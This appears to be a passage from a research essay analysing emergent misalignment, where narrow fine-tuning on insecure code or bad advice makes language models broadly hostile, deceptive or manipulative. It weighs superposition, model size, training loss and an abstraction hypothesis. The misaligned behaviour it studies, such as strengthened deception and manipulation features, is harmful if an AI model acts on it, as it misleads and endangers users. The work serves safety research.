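A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to explain the spread of misbehavior. If, for example, the directions for insecure code and hostility have a cosine of 0.3, strengthening the first by 1 also strengthens the second by 0.3, even if the model has learned no connection between the two concepts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper compared the training data with a harmful direction and confirmed that the two share a space that pushes answers toward harm.

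On its own, this mechanism implies that narrow fine-tuning should change larger models less broadly, which is the opposite of the trend to be explained. Two random directions in an n-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.031 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.014 for 5,120. A larger model has more room to keep unrelated features apart, so accidental overlap should shrink unless the number of features grows fast enough to fill the extra space.

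The overlap may not be accidental, because models could place features close together when they tend to occur together or mean similar things. Better representations might then bring insecure code and hostility closer as models grow. But this version of the explanation relies on learned similarity of meaning. Vetter and colleagues' steering results also support meaningful overlap, since steering with random features almost never caused misalignment, while steering with features for harmful characters sometimes did.

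### What else changes with size

Even if all these mechanisms were wrong, size might not be what makes larger models change more, because four other things tend to vary with size.

The first explanation is pre-training data. The TinyLlama result suggests that more data can make alignment easier to reverse in a model of fixed size, so data alone could produce at least a trend in erosion. Comparing models of two sizes trained on the same text would control for this.

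The amount of safety training could also produce a trend, but there is little sign that it produced the insecure-code trend. If initial alignment alone explained the link between size and the insecure-code effect, size could not correlate with the effect more strongly than initial alignment does. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 for size and only 0.15, ignoring the sign, for initial alignment. However, the p-values imply about 23 training runs, so the true correlation for initial alignment could be as high as about 0.5. A model's initial alignment score is also only a rough measure of how much safety training it received.

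Differences in coherence could create a trend in the measurements without one in the models' behavior, since a judge can miss hostility in unclear answers. This is a serious concern for models with one or two billion parameters, but it poorly explains the gap between models with 70 billion and 671 billion, since a model with 70 billion parameters already writes clear sentences.

Learning rates and the resulting fit to the data are the most troublesome of the four. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment rose as training loss fell. Larger models tend to reach a lower loss from the same training. Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same examples for the same number of passes and at the same learning rate, with these final losses:

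| Training data | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| Extreme sports | 1.045 | 1.015 |
| Risky financial advice | 1.097 | 1.063 |

If misalignment depends on how far training has gone, larger models' lower loss could explain the whole trend. But part of the difference in loss probably existed before fine-tuning, because larger models predict most text better, so a fairer comparison would match models by how far their loss had fallen. Learning rates that favor large models could also produce the trend, since a much lower rate removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment.

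### Rivals that can be true alongside abstraction

Some of these explanations are more compatible with the abstraction hypothesis than the papers proposing them suggest. Closeness predicts which prompts a change will affect, but abstraction could make those prompts close. A shared prefix could be where a model stores a general disposition, since a trait that affects every conversation has to be active in every conversation. Regularizing the prefix would then reduce the spread under either explanation.

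Erosion can also occur alongside a trait. Vetter and colleagues found that bad data both weakened features for the assistant's identity and strengthened features for deception and manipulation. A larger model might represent "be a safe assistant" as one general rule, while a smaller one has many local habits. Damage to that rule would then affect more of the larger model's behavior. This would be a version of the abstraction hypothesis in which the model loses a good character instead of gaining a bad one.

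The two versions make different predictions about base models. If fine-tuning only removes a good character, the damaged model should answer roughly as its base model would, and fine-tuning a base model should have little effect. The large effects in the Llama and DeepSeek base models suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Accidental feature overlap and differences in training fit are harder to reconcile with abstraction. Accidental overlap predicts that the effects of fine-tuning will spread less as models grow. If differences in training fit explain the size trend, it could disappear once researchers compare models that have learned the same amount.
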